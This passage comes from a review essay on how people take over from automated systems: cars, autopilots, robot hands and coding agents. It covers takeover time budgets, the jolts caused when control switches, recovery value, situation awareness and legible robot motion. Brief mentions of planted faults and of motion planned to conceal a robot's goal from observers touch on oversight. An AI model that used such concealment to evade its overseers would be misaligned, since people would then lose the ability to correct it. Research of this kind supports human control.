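2.65 s + 6.00 s = 8.65 s.

On these figures, the time budget should be more than twice as long as the takeover time. But in eight of the ten experiments, the recommended budget was the longest one tested. If a team compares 4 seconds with 7 and finds 7 better, it cannot tell whether 10 would have been better still. The average recommended budget of 6.00 seconds therefore depends heavily on which budgets the experimenters tried.

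A more direct approach is to vary the buffer itself. According to Liang and colleagues, Q. Li, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested buffers of 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds and found that 4 seconds was the shortest that kept collisions within a preset limit.

Takeover times are also right-skewed, which is a further problem for any budget based on an average. Nobody can respond in much less than half a second, but some people take many seconds, so the slow drivers are much further from the average than the fast ones. For illustration, suppose that takeover times follow a log-normal distribution, a standard right-skewed curve, with a mean of 2.65 seconds and a standard deviation half as large. Several of the experiments in the review have a ratio close to that. An 8.65-second budget would then give the following results.

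| Driver | Takeover time | Buffer remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Median driver | 2.4 s | 6.3 s |
| Slower than 90% of drivers | 4.3 s | 4.3 s |
| Slower than 95% | 5.2 s | 3.5 s |
| Slower than 99% | 7.1 s | 1.5 s |

If these drivers had only 2.65 seconds to take over, which was the mean takeover time, 41% of them would run out of time before making any deliberate input. With 8.65 seconds, nearly everyone responds in time, but about 8% have less than 4 seconds left when they do, which would be a lot of people on a road with thousands of takeovers a day.

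The real tail may be worse than the illustration. Zhang and colleagues point out that published averages leave out participants who never respond, and that serious accidents may come from extremely rare cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep. They also found that takeover times tended to vary more in conditions where the average was higher (a correlation of 0.82). Adding the same 6 seconds to every predicted average would therefore protect a smaller share of drivers in the conditions where takeovers are slower.

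Misjudging the time budget is much less dangerous if the car has a safe response when nobody takes over, such as stopping. The simulator study *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* let some drivers sleep in a reclined seat. The car raised the seat, sounded an alarm and gave them 30 seconds, after which it came to a standstill.

Liang and colleagues argue against making the time budget as long as the sensors allow. They propose that takeover outcomes follow an inverted U as the budget grows. With too little time, drivers overreact or crash. More time improves the outcome until drivers have all they can use. Beyond that point, they expect a moderate decline, because an early request is inefficient and can feel like a false alarm, which the driver may ignore.

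Nobody has measured the whole curve. The rising side has good support, since many experiments have found worse takeovers with very short budgets. The evidence for the falling side is mostly about comfort and efficiency. The experiments that Liang and colleagues cite found that safety stopped improving as budgets grew very long, which suggests a plateau. Whether the curve falls therefore depends on how much weight the outcome score gives to the driver's experience, and drivers do not always prefer the shorter budget. In a study by Yin and Pan (2020), older drivers preferred 45 seconds to 15. Liang and colleagues expect the peak to shift with the driver's predicted takeover time, and they call for simulator experiments with budgets ranging from far too short to far too long.

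### The driving policy hardly varies

We can learn a lot from this research about which drivers, distractions and alarms lead to faster takeovers, but very little about which driving policies do. Zhang and colleagues coded 18 features of each experiment, including the participants' age, the type of alarm and whether the driver was holding a device, but none of them describes how the automation drove. The closest is the level of automation. Takeovers were slower at Level 3 and above than at Level 2, but drivers at the higher levels were also more likely to have another task and tended to have more time to take over, so the difference can't be attributed to the policy.

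Each experiment usually keeps the policy fixed. Kuehn and colleagues' automated car drove at 120 km/h, kept 60 metres behind any vehicle ahead and detected every situation that it could not handle. Fixing the policy is a sensible way to compare drivers who were reading with drivers who were playing Tetris, but it does not show whether a car that kept 90 metres back, or slowed down earlier, would have been easier to take over from.

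The way an automated car drives before and during a handover can give the driver more time to respond. In the emergency that Zeeb and colleagues tested, the car followed the vehicle ahead at a distance of 2.5, 3.0 or 3.5 seconds, and that vehicle changed lanes 1.5 seconds before reaching an obstacle. At constant speed, the driver would have had 4.0, 4.5 or 5.0 seconds before a collision. The automation also began to brake moderately when it issued the takeover request, which extended these times to 4.9, 5.7 and 6.6 seconds. Following at 3.5 seconds instead of 2.5 and braking during the handover together raised the time available from 4.0 to 6.6 seconds, with no change to the driver or the alarm. However, Zeeb and colleagues compared drivers by where they had looked, and did not report whether the longer distance led to better takeovers.

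*Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* reports on 30 participants who took over in 18 simulated scenarios. The scenarios varied in visibility, time headway (the following distance in seconds), and how sharply the vehicle ahead changed speed. Headway had no significant effect on reaction time, which averaged 3.12 seconds, but it did affect takeover control time, which was measured separately. Measuring only reaction time would therefore have missed an effect of headway, which the policy controls.

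The experiments also concentrate on handovers that the car requests, but drivers sometimes take over unasked because they want to change lanes or distrust what the car is doing. *The effect of varying levels of vehicle automation*, which studied drivers who switched off the automation to overtake, notes that little research exists on such takeovers in non-urgent situations. Takeover time, as defined here, cannot be measured when a driver takes over unasked, because there is no request to measure it from. Researchers can still compare how well drivers control the car afterwards.

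## Can the operator keep the task going once control has changed hands?

A driver who takes the wheel promptly may still find the car drifting out of its lane or braking hard. What happens next depends on her skill, how smoothly control passed to her, and the state in which the policy left the car. The first problems can appear within a fraction of a second. They include transients, which are unwanted disturbances in motion or commands caused by the switch of control itself, such as the gesture jump that makes a robot drop its drill.

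### Matching the outgoing command

Transients occur because the outgoing and incoming controllers rarely issue the same command at the moment of the switch. Suppose the policy is holding a robot's finger joint at 40 degrees, and the operator's own finger is bent at 10 degrees when she presses the pedal:

- Direct switch: 40° → 10°, a jump of 30°.
- Matched switch: 40° → 10° + 30° = 40°, no jump.

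In the matched switch, the software stores the 30-degree difference and adds it to every later command. If the operator bends her finger by another 5 degrees, the robot's finger moves to 45 degrees.

Control engineers use a technique called bumpless transfer, in which they initialise the incoming controller so that its first output equals the outgoing controller's last output. The technique is routine in factories, where an automatic controller typically keeps a running total of past errors and uses it to set something like a steam valve. If that total started from zero after a worker had been setting the valve by hand, the valve could move suddenly. Engineers therefore start the total at the value that reproduces the worker's last setting.

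Designers can't initialise a person in the same way, but they can offset the operator's input, as in the example, or keep her controls moving in step with the machine, as Tang and Zhi's leader arms do. With a 30-degree offset, however, the robot's finger is still bent by 30 degrees when the operator's is straight. To open it fully, she has to release control, bend her finger and start again.

Bumpless transfer also matches only the commands. If the policy is driving the arm towards a table at half a metre per second, the arm will still be heading for the table at that speed after a perfectly smooth takeover. An experimenter can use the size of the jump to judge whether the switch did any damage, but not how bad the situation already was.

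### Limits on transients in aircraft

Under the US airworthiness rule for autopilots on large aeroplanes, 14 CFR 25.1329, a transient is a disturbance in the aircraft's control or flight path that doesn't fit the crew's inputs or the environment. The online text of the rule, eCFR's *Flight guidance system*, contains these limits:

| Event | Worst permitted result |
|---|---|
| The crew engages the autopilot, or its mode or sensor changes | Minor transient |
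| The autopilot disengages in normal conditions | Minor transient |
| The autopilot disengages in rare or abnormal conditions | Significant transient |
| The crew forces the controls against the autopilot | No potential hazard |

A minor transient may cause some discomfort, but it doesn't significantly reduce safety margins and is well within the crew's ability to handle. A significant transient may cause non-fatal injuries, but recovery must still not require "exceptional piloting skill, alertness, or strength". Both definitions depend on what the pilot has to do, not on a number of degrees or metres, so the same lurch could be minor at high altitude and significant near the ground. This is a sensible way to define severity, but somebody has to judge what counts as exceptional skill.

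*Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014), a circular from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, describes one accepted way to show compliance. To test an override, a pilot pushes on the controls while the autopilot is engaged, gently at first and then more and more abruptly. Evaluators watch how the aircraft responds during the push and after the pilot lets go. The autopilot should disengage under a significant force, which on some aircraft is 25 pounds (about 111 newtons) outside the approach phase. It should not disengage if a pilot bumps the control column while getting into the seat.

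A lighter push can cause a subtler problem. An aircraft's trim system slowly adjusts the tail so that nobody has to hold a steady force on the controls. If a pilot leans on the column without disengaging the autopilot, the automatic trim may gradually adjust to oppose her. When the autopilot disconnects, the accumulated trim can pitch the aircraft sharply. The FAA therefore recommends testing a sustained push below the disengagement force. If the autopilot has no automatic cut-out, the pilot overrides it for an extended period, then presses the disconnect button, and the evaluators assess the transient.

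The same danger can build up without any input from the pilot. An autopilot may hold the wings level despite uneven ice on them by applying more and more roll control until it reaches the limit of its authority. The flight path hardly changes, but the aircraft becomes harder to take over. If the autopilot then disengages, the aircraft rolls and may catch the pilot by surprise. According to the FAA, crews in some past cases didn't know that their autopilot had been working at its limit for a long time. Under the heading "bark before bite", the FAA recommends an alert early enough for the pilot to take over deliberately.

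For tests of autopilot failures, the FAA sets the pilot's delay in advance. The test pilot normally takes at least 1 second to recognise the failure, then waits another 3 seconds before acting in climb, cruise or descent, or another 1 second on approach, where pilots watch more closely. The pilot must then return the aircraft to normal flight without a dangerous manoeuvre or excessive force on the controls. When the test concerns height lost during an approach, the recovery should add no more than about 0.5 g, half the normal pull of gravity.

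Driving experiments usually keep the automation fixed and measure how long the person needs to take over. The FAA instead fixes the pilot's delay at 3 seconds and checks whether the aircraft is still recoverable at the end of it. This allows a fair comparison between two autopilots. But the 3 seconds is an assumption, and some drivers in the takeover studies needed far longer, even with an alarm sounding.

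### Limits on force in cars

Rules for cars place more emphasis on the effort needed to override the system. UN Regulation 79, on steering equipment, requires that drivers be able to override assisted steering at any time by a deliberate action. For corrective or emergency steering, it limits the force needed to 50 newtons, roughly the weight of 5 kilograms. Law Insider's *Overriding force test Sample Clauses* reproduces a matching test for automatically commanded steering. The car follows a curve at 80 to 90% of the maximum sideways acceleration its manufacturer specifies, and it passes if the driver can steer out of the lane against the system with less than 50 newtons of force.

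OICA, the international association of carmakers, supported the 50-newton cap with a bench study in which all participants agreed that this force was easy to handle. However, the study did not include traffic, and the cap covers only the effort of starting a takeover. If the system suddenly lets go while a driver is pushing with 50 newtons, the driver will still be pushing just as hard, and the car may swerve. The FAA's release test checks for this kind of problem.

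UN Regulation 157, from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers automated lane keeping at up to 130 km/h. It requires the car to keep driving after it has asked the driver to take over. The warning must intensify within 4 seconds. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, which normally brings it to a stop. The manoeuvre can start no sooner than 10 seconds after the request, except after a severe failure.

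For a planned event, such as the end of a suitable road, the car must request a takeover early enough to stop before the event if nobody takes over. At a steady 130 km/h, the car covers 361 metres in 10 seconds. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, the most the manoeuvre should normally use, takes another 163 metres and 9 seconds. The car would therefore have to issue the request at least 524 metres ahead. The driver can still take over while the car is braking, so she has up to 19 seconds, and the later she takes over during the braking, the slower the car will be moving.

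When a driver turns the wheel to take over, the automation yields only if the force and duration exceed a threshold. Regulation 157 doesn't specify the force in newtons, so the manufacturer chooses the threshold, makes it depend partly on whether the driver is paying attention, and justifies it to the testing service. After the switch, corrective steering may stay on and fade out gradually to get the driver used to steering again. This serves much the same purpose as bumpless transfer, but it is optional. The regulation's provisions on override and deactivation don't limit transients as aviation rules do.

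The car may also weaken or suppress an input that would cause an imminent collision, and may delay the handover during an emergency manoeuvre. An override that always worked would be easier to test, but it would let a startled driver swerve into a lorry. Anyone scoring intervenability therefore needs to know what would have happened if the car had followed a blocked input before counting the block as a fault.

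### A smoother takeover of a robot hand

Li and colleagues measured the transient itself. They recorded the commands to the joints of a 21-jointed robot hand just before and just after each switch, and calculated

jump = ‖*q*(after) − *q*(before)‖,

where *q* is the list of joint commands. This means squaring the change at each joint, adding the squares and taking the square root. In each trial, the operator secured a grasp by teleoperation, let the policy run, and then switched to manual control three times. Ten trials gave 30 switches for each combination of task and method.

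Their own method passes on only the movement of the operator's fingertips since she pressed the pedal. At every step, the software scales that movement for hand size and searches for joint angles that reproduce it. A second term in the calculation counts for more as her thumb and fingertip approach each other, so that pinching stays precise. The calculation also penalizes collisions between the robot's fingers and abrupt joint movements.

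On a task called Bread Clip, direct teleoperation caused an average jump of 0.0438. The new method cut this to 0.000068, a factor of about 640, which is the paper's headline reduction of 99.8%. On the drill, the jump fell from 0.0275 to 0.000265, a factor of about 100, or 99.0%. The jump under direct teleoperation was smaller on the drill because the robot's hand was already closed around the handle, in a pose closer to the operator's.

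The smaller jumps on the drill still loosened the trigger finger, so a jump's size is a poor measure of its harm. The formula also treats all joints alike. A jump of 0.0275 could come from one joint moving by 0.0275 or from all 21 joints moving by 0.006 each. Moving one trigger-finger joint by 0.0275 stops the drill, but spreading the jump across all the joints may not. Li and colleagues also recorded whether each grasp held, which is a more useful measure, and nearly all did with their method. In the one failure on Bread Clip, the handover went well and the operator lost the grasp afterwards.

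In a second experiment, Li and colleagues tested what operators could do once they had control, comparing their method with direct teleoperation and two simpler forms of relative control. One adds a fixed offset to each joint command, like the matched switch above. The other, Jacobian mapping, converts each small movement of the operator's fingertips into joint movements.

| Measure | New method | Direct teleoperation | Joint offsets | Jacobian mapping |
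|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving small parts: average time | 42.8 s | 52.9 s | 56.7 s | 68.0 s |
| Moving small parts: retries over 10 trials | 1 | 8 | 9 | 14 |
| Picking up the drill: average time | 14.4 s | 15.5 s | 17.3 s | 19.4 s |
| Picking up the drill: trigger worked | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Joint offsets were slower than direct teleoperation on both tasks. They reduce the jump when control switches, but errors accumulate during fast movements and leave the robot's fingers in awkward positions. An experimenter who measured only the jump would have preferred joint offsets, and operators would have dropped parts as a result.

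Direct teleoperation did best on the drill's trigger. Li and colleagues explain that their finger mapping differs slightly from the operator's true hand pose, so operators, who couldn't feel the trigger, sometimes needed a moment to adapt. The explanation is plausible, but the difference between 8 successes and 10 could easily be chance. If the two methods were equally good and 18 of the 20 trials succeeded, a gap at least this large in either direction would arise almost half the time.

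Only two operators took part, each completing five trials per task with each method. On the parts task, the new method saved the first operator 3.9 seconds and the second 16.3, so most of the average gain of 10.1 seconds came from one person. The method may help weaker operators most, or the second operator may just have had particular trouble with direct teleoperation.

The operators also began this second experiment already in control. Li and colleagues designed it this way to separate manual skill from the effects of the switch. The completion times therefore don't measure recovery, because no operator had to rescue a half-finished grasp or work out what the policy had been doing. In the first experiment the policy did run before the switch, but it started from a firm grasp that the operator had made herself.

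Li and colleagues mainly wanted to collect training data. They began with a policy trained on 20 hours of teleoperation across three tasks: unscrewing an assembly with a drill, unscrewing one by hand, and moving small parts. They then retrained copies of it, each with one extra hour of a different kind of data. Policies retrained on interventions outperformed those given an extra hour of ordinary teleoperation by 19% on average, measured by completed sub-goals over ten runs per task. Data from a "copilot" mode, in which the policy stayed in control while the operator adjusted its movements, generally worked better than data from full takeovers. The researchers suggest that copilot data stays closer to the situations the policy normally gets into. These scores measure how well the policies work alone, and the researchers did not test whether the retrained policies were any easier to take over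 from.

### Recovery value and the takeover curve

The recovery value of a state *s*, written *R*(*s*), is the probability that a given operator completes the task if she takes over in *s*. If the task has a score, such as the amount of rice moved, *R*(*s*) is her expected score. In reinforcement learning terms, *R*(*s*) is the value function of the operator's own policy, *h*, evaluated at a state that the learned policy π has produced.

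UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), on driver assistance, uses a related concept, "controllability", to mean the likelihood that somebody or something can still prevent harm once a situation has become dangerous. Recovery value is more demanding, because an operator who sets the drill safely down on the bench has avoided harm but must also be able to pick it up again and finish the task.

*R*(*s*) applies to a single state. To compare policies, an experimenter can let each one run many times, hand over control at a chosen moment *t*, and average the operator's results. Repeating this for several moments gives a takeover curve:

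*C*(*t*) = average of *R*(*s*) over the states *s* that the policy reaches at moment *t*.

In an invented example, two policies perform the drill task, one with a firm grip and the other by balancing the drill between two fingers. Each completes 90% of its runs without help. An operator who does the whole task herself completes 80%.

| Moment of handover | Operator has done everything so far | Firm-grip policy so far | Balancing policy so far |
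|---|---|---|---|
| Before the arm moves | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Hand above the drill | 82% | 82% | 80% |
| Drill lifted | 88% | 86% | 60% |
| Bit turning in the screw | 92% | 88% | 30% |
| Screw tight, drill still in the hand | 98% | 96% | 85% |

The second column gives the baseline, which is the operator's chance of finishing when she has brought the task to that point herself. The three curves start together because no one has acted yet. Taking over from the firm-grip policy never lowers her chance by more than 4 percentage points from the baseline, whereas taking over from the balancing policy while the bit is turning lowers it by 62.

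The last row has to be read against a baseline for the same stage. After the balancing policy has tightened the screw, the operator only has to put the drill down, and she succeeds 85% of the time. When she has tightened the screw herself, she succeeds at that step 98% of the time. Comparing the 85% with the 80% she achieves alone from the start would be misleading, because success tends to rise towards the end of any task as less can still go wrong.

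The experimenter also has to decide whether to count runs that fail before the handover. Suppose a policy drops the drill beyond reach in 20 of 100 runs, and the operator finishes 72 of the remaining 80. Her success rate is 90% if the failed runs are left out and 72% if they are counted. Leaving them out is fair if the experiment is meant to measure what she can do with the states she receives. But it also makes a policy look easier to take over from when its worst runs fail before anyone can step in, so the results should include both figures.

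### How many takeovers a curve needs

Robotics experiments often have ten trials per condition. If the operator succeeds in 9 of 10 takeovers from the firm-grip policy while the bit is turning, a standard 95% confidence interval for her true success rate runs from about 60% to 98%. If she succeeds in 3 of 10 with the balancing policy, the interval runs from about 11% to 60%. Ten trials per policy are just enough to detect a drop this large.

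Even the coarse version of the table, with ten trials in each cell, takes 150 trials, and ten per cell is too few to detect the finer differences. An experimenter would need nearly 900 takeovers in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap between 92% and 88% at the usual 5% significance level.

These calculations assume that the takeovers are independent, but repeated trials with the same person aren't. A hundred takeovers by two operators give a good estimate of how those two perform, but a poor one for operators in general. People also improve with practice, as drivers did between their first and second takeovers, so the order of the conditions has to vary between participants. An experimenter can save a simulator state and give exactly the same one to many people, but can only approximate it on a real robot. Surrogate operators, models that stand in for people, would make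 large numbers of trials practical if they failed in the same places as people do.

When takeovers happen matters as much as how many there are. If the experimenter picks the moments at random, most takeovers will interrupt a policy that was doing fine, so the results will show how well people cope with unnecessary or precautionary takeovers. Operators more often need to step in after something has gone wrong, when the task is in a worse state. If the experimenter instead lets operators decide when to step in, she gets only the problems they noticed. A cautious operator who steps in early will also start from easier states than a patient one, which makes the policy seem easier to take over from. Planting faults, as Anthropic did with its dangerous commands, avoids these problems, but the planted faults may not resemble the policy's real ones.

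No published experiment appears to have interrupted a learned robot policy at sampled moments and counted how often people then finished the task. Li and colleagues used a similar design, with three switches per trial, but they scored whether the grasp survived. Driving researchers do interrupt at planned moments and track the car for up to a minute while the steering settles, but they seldom compare driving policies.

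### What makes a state hard to recover from

Momentum is the simplest reason a task can fail after the operator takes over. Suppose a robot arm is moving at 0.5 metres per second towards a table 20 centimetres away. The operator reacts in 0.3 seconds, and the arm can then slow down by 2 metres per second every second. It travels 15 centimetres before she acts and needs another 6 to stop, so it hits the table. At half the speed, it stops after 9 centimetres. A policy that slows down near hard surfaces gives the operator more time while barely lowering its success rate.

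Other states are hard to take over because they last only under constant correction, as when the autopilot holds a lopsided, icy aircraft level or a robot balances a drill on two fingers. An experimenter can easily look for such states without an operator by freezing the policy's last command in a simulator for a second or two, about as long as a person needs to respond, and checking whether the grasp survives. A state that fails this test may still be recoverable, since an operator who was already alert could act sooner, but the operator would have no time to hesitate.

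Some steps can't be undone. Once a robot has stripped a screw's thread, or a software agent has sent a payment to the wrong account, even a perfect operator may be unable to complete the task. Two policies can take the same steps but differ in how long they delay the irreversible one. A shopping agent that fills in every form before paying for anything is easier for an operator to take over from than one that pays for each item as it goes.

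Whether a step counts as irreversible can depend on the scoring. In *Real-Time Operator Takeover for Visuomotor Diffusion Policy Training*, Moletta, Welle and colleagues (2025) had robot arms scoop rice from one bowl into another, put a pen in a box and fold trousers. The rice score was the weight moved in 45 seconds, so a robot that spilled one scoop could go back for more. A dropped pen made the whole trial a failure, even if it landed where the robot could easily have picked it up. Under the pen rule, an operator who took over just after the drop would have a recovery value of zero, regardless of skill.

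In Moletta and colleagues' study, the operator watched the policy work and squeezed a trigger on a virtual-reality controller to take over. Releasing the trigger returned control to the policy. The controller sent velocities rather than positions to the robot, so the operator's hand didn't have to match the robot's pose at the moment of the switch. Moletta and colleagues describe the takeover as seamless, but they did not measure whether the switch caused a transient.

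The operator stepped in when the robot was in trouble or heading for it, steered it back to a good state, and let the policy continue. These takeovers seem to have been short. The 60 full demonstrations of rice scooping lasted 869.0 seconds in total, or about 14.5 seconds each. A second set, with 20 of those demonstrations and 40 takeovers, lasted 465.6 seconds. If those 20 demonstrations were of average length, the takeovers lasted about 4.4 seconds each, including the recorded moments just before the operator stepped in.

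An operator who can hand control back has an easier job than one who must finish alone, because she only has to reach a state that the policy can handle. This suggests a second version of recovery value, the chance that the task succeeds when the operator may return control whenever she likes. For a policy that is skilled but occasionally gets stuck, this could be much higher than the first version. Moletta and colleagues report how the retrained policies performed but not how often the operator's rescues succeeded, so neither figure can be calculated from their data.

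The retraining itself worked well. Each policy had ten trials:

| Training data | Rice moved | Pen in box | Trousers folded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 demonstrations | 4.0 g | 30% / 40% | 30% / 30% |
| 40 demonstrations | 19.8 g | 60% / 40% | 57.5% / 45% |
| 20 demonstrations and 20 takeovers | 35.4 g | 100% / 90% | 70% / 70% |
| 60 demonstrations | 41.0 g | 60% / 70% | 70% / 70% |
| 20 demonstrations and 40 takeovers | 49.2 g | 90% / 100% | 82.5% / 80% |

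The paired figures are for a wrist camera and a camera overlooking the scene. Replacing demonstrations with the same number of takeovers helped in every comparison, even though the takeovers were shorter. With only ten trials, some of the smaller gains could be luck, but Li and colleagues found the same pattern with a different robot and interface, which makes it more convincing.

Retraining could still make the remaining takeovers harder. A retrained policy may stop making the simple mistakes that an operator could have fixed in 4 seconds but continue to make the rare ones that she can't fix at all. Its success rate would rise, but the recovery value of its remaining failures would fall.

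Moletta and colleagues also looked for a signal that a policy was starting to fail. They used the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an observation lies from the average of the training data, allowing for how much the data vary in each direction. In one rice trial, the weakest policy moved its spoon outside the target bowl after about 25 seconds and stayed stuck until the end. Its Mahalanobis distance peaked at around 160, while those of two stronger policies started at around 40 and stayed well below the weakest policy's throughout the trial.

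The measure was less good at telling good policies apart. The best policy and the one trained on 60 demonstrations had similar distances but moved different amounts of rice. Distances also rose when the robot stopped abruptly at the end of a trial and shook its camera, even though this was harmless.

A more basic problem with using the distance as a guide to recovery value is that it measures how unfamiliar a state is to the policy, rather than how difficult it is for a person. Anyone can move a stuck spoon back over a bowl, even if the camera image is very unfamiliar to the policy. If the policy has practised balancing a drill in a two-finger grip thousands of times, the distance would be low, but an operator who took over would probably drop the drill.

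## Can the operator tell what the policy has done and what state it has left?

An operator can easily move a stuck spoon back over a bowl if she can see that it is stuck. If she looks up from other work and can't tell whether the robot is pausing, aiming or failing, she has to find out first, and the task may get worse while she does. It can be even harder to tell what the policy did earlier. For example, four screw heads may look identical even though the policy gave up on the third after two attempts.

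### Questioning the operator

Researchers who study pilots and control-room staff call the knowledge she needs situation awareness. Mica Endsley's account of it, the most widely used, has three levels. At the first, the operator perceives the relevant facts, such as a drill bit turning and a motor slowing down. At the second, she understands what they mean together, in this case that the screw is nearly tight. At the third, she projects what will happen next, which is that the thread will strip within a second or two. An operator who reaches only the first level can describe the scene accurately and still release the trigger too late.

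The usual test is the freeze probe. The experimenter pauses a simulation, normally blanks the screens, and asks the operator about the situation at that moment. For the drill task, the questions might be which screws are tight, whether the bit is turning and where the arm will go next. The experimenter checks her answers against the simulator's data, and her score is the share she gets right. *Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT)*, a summary of the best-known version of the test, explains that experimenters don't wait until afterwards to ask because people forget, reconstruct what they must have known, and overgeneralise. The pauses come at random moments so that operators can't prepare for them.

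In *Measuring Situation Awareness in Complex Systems*, Salmon and colleagues compared freeze probes with interviews and post-trial self-ratings. Only the freeze-probe scores correlated significantly with participants' performance on a planning task. Scores from the three methods did not correlate with one another, so the methods were probably measuring different things.

Freeze probes did much worse in an experiment on monitoring. For about ten minutes, 86 people watched six dials and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a threshold. Every 90 seconds the screen went blank and they wrote down the state of the dials. Their answers were poor and only weakly related to how many crossings they caught, so people can evidently watch a dial well without memorising it. Performance was more strongly correlated (0.78) with how often they had been looking at the right dial when its pointer crossed.

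An operator who takes over can keep looking at the bench, so blanking the scene makes the test harder than her job. To measure state legibility, it makes more sense to leave the scene in view and time her answers, as in the situation present assessment method. If people need 2 seconds to find the loose screw in one policy's half-finished work and 15 seconds in another's, the first policy's work is more legible, even if everyone gets the right answer.

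An experimenter can't pause a real drill mid-turn to question the operator. In *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied recordings of electrical activity and blood oxygen in the brain as measures that need no pause. In a simulated takeover, the experimenter can take the simpler approach of asking the questions when control switches to the operator. But the questions give the operator time to think, so the experimenter would need separate trials to measure how well she recovers.

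### What watching does to awareness

People who have only been watching an automated system are often slow to take over when it fails, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop performance problem. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that recommends decisions, and studied what happened after it failed. Lower situation awareness was associated with slower decisions. The amount of control participants kept was a major factor in how much awareness they lost. Endsley and Kiris thought participants most likely lost awareness because they shifted from actively processing information to passively receiving it.

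Legibility may depend partly on what the operator was doing before the takeover. If one policy requires her approval at every step and another runs silently, she may understand the first policy's half-finished work sooner just because she was involved in it. To find out which policy leaves more legible states, an experimenter would have to give the operator the same role under both policies, or hand the frozen states to someone who had watched neither.

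Slides from SA Technologies, Endsley's company, list other causes, including lapses in vigilance, complacency and changes in feedback. For example, someone watching a robot drive a screw can't feel it tighten, as they would if they were turning the screwdriver by hand. The slides also cite the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg, where the crew may have entered a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant an angle of 3.3 degrees. At an approach speed of 140 knots, that angle would be only about 820 feet per minute. If so, the autopilot correctly followed the instruction it was given, but the crew misunderstood what that instruction was.

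One remedy is to leave part of the work to the operator. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored intermediate levels of automation for this purpose. But doing that work takes up attention that the automation was supposed to free. A policy whose behaviour she can understand at a glance would take less of her attention.

### Motion that reveals its goal

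Robotics researchers have studied this question for single movements. Anca Dragan and colleagues call a robot's motion legible if an observer can quickly and confidently infer its goal after seeing only part of the path. They distinguish this from predictable motion, which is what an observer would expect if she already knew the goal. The most predictable path is usually the shortest, but it can leave the goal unclear for some time.

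Their formula for goal inference, which *Anticipatory Human-Robot Collaboration via Multi-Objective Trajectory Optimization* (2020) restates, rests on the idea that robots don't take pointless detours. For each possible goal *G*, the detour *d* is

*d*(*G*) = length of the path so far + shortest distance from here to *G* − shortest distance from the start to *G*.

The smaller the detour, the likelier the goal. If all goals were equally likely at the start, then

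*P*(*G* | path so far) = exp(−*d*(*G*)) / sum of exp(−*d*) over all possible goals.

Suppose a drill and a screwdriver lie 20 cm apart on a bench. The robot's hand starts 40 cm back from the line between them, opposite the midpoint, and it is going for the drill on the left. Here are two ways it could spend the first 10 cm of the movement:

| First 10 cm | Detour if the goal is the drill | Detour if the goal is the screwdriver | Probability of the drill |
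|---|---|---|---|
| Straight towards the drill | 0 cm | 1.5 cm | 82% |
| Swinging out to the left, 6 cm across and 8 cm forward | 1.0 cm | 4.5 cm | 97% |

The robot makes its goal much clearer by going 1 cm out of its way. But the percentages depend on the units. With distances in millimetres, the same formula would make the observer almost certain in both cases. The formula can rank paths, but predicting how sure a real person would be requires fitting a scale to people's actual guesses.

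Researchers score a whole movement by averaging the probability of the true goal over time, giving early moments more weight. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026), which uses the formula to study when people correct a robot, sets the weight to the time remaining. In a ten-second reach, the probability after one second counts nine times as much as the probability after nine seconds. Dragan and colleagues also included a penalty for length, because a robot could otherwise raise its score by swinging unreasonably far.

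The early weighting suits an observer who watches from the start, but an operator may look up at any point. *Legibot* (2024), a method for service robots, does not assume continuous observation. It leaves out parts of the path that lie outside the observer's field of view and encourages the robot to stay where the observer can see it. For takeovers, the score should similarly begin when the operator looks up.

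User tests generally support legible motion. According to *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025), earlier studies confirmed that it conveys a robot's intent more effectively and found that it can improve people's trust and comfort. But *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) found that the benefit in a hallway depended on whether the person was distracted and on how the planner represented the robot's intent. That dependence on distraction is a serious complication for takeover, because distracted operators most need help reading the situation.

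Legible motion could provoke unnecessary takeovers. An operator who told the robot to fetch the drill already knows the goal and expects a straight path. If legible motion swings the hand out to the left, she may think something has gone wrong. Predictable motion would probably serve her better. Legible motion is more helpful to an operator when the policy chooses its own order of steps.

*SLOT-V* (2022) learns the model of the observer from data instead of using a hand-written formula. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) uses diffusion models, which generate a movement by gradually refining random noise, to control how strongly the movement expresses its goal. Moletta and colleagues' rice-scooping policies were also diffusion models, so the technique is close to what learned robot policies already use. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*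 (2026) plans for several observers at once and can conceal the goal from some of them. Designers can evidently adjust how much a movement reveals separately from whether it reaches its goal.

All of this concerns where the robot is going. An operator who correctly infers that the hand is reaching for the drill still doesn't know whether the robot has already tried the third screw and failed.

### Taking over half-finished code

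The value of knowing what was done before a handoff is easier to measure with software, because an experimenter can copy every file and restart from the same point. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted a coding agent partway through its work and had a second agent finish the job. They define "handoff debt" as the extra work the second agent has to do because the first agent's work is opaque or incomplete.

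They took 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports and feature requests from open-source projects, each with tests to check the solution. They chose tasks that people had estimated would take between 15 minutes and 4 hours. An agent running on the Qwen model started each task, and the researchers interrupted it at up to three points:

- after its first edit to the program's source code (75 cases);
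- after the first test or other check that followed such an edit (75 cases);
- after its first edit in response to a failed check (31 cases, because many runs never got that far).

This produced 181 handover points. At each one, the researchers froze the files and gave them to a successor along with the original task. The successor received one of four views of the history: the files only, a full log of the predecessor's actions and their results, a free-form summary, or a structured note. The structured note had fixed headings for details such as which files had changed, what the last test showed, what remained uncertain and what to do next. With three successor models (Qwen, Gemma and Devstral), there were 181 × 4 × 3 = 2,172 runs.

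The files, the successor and the point of interruption are the same in all four views, so any systematic difference in recovery value between the views comes from the information about the past. Recovery value also depends on the quality of the state the predecessor left and on the successor's skill, but this design holds both fixed. Few human takeover experiments can separate these influences as cleanly.

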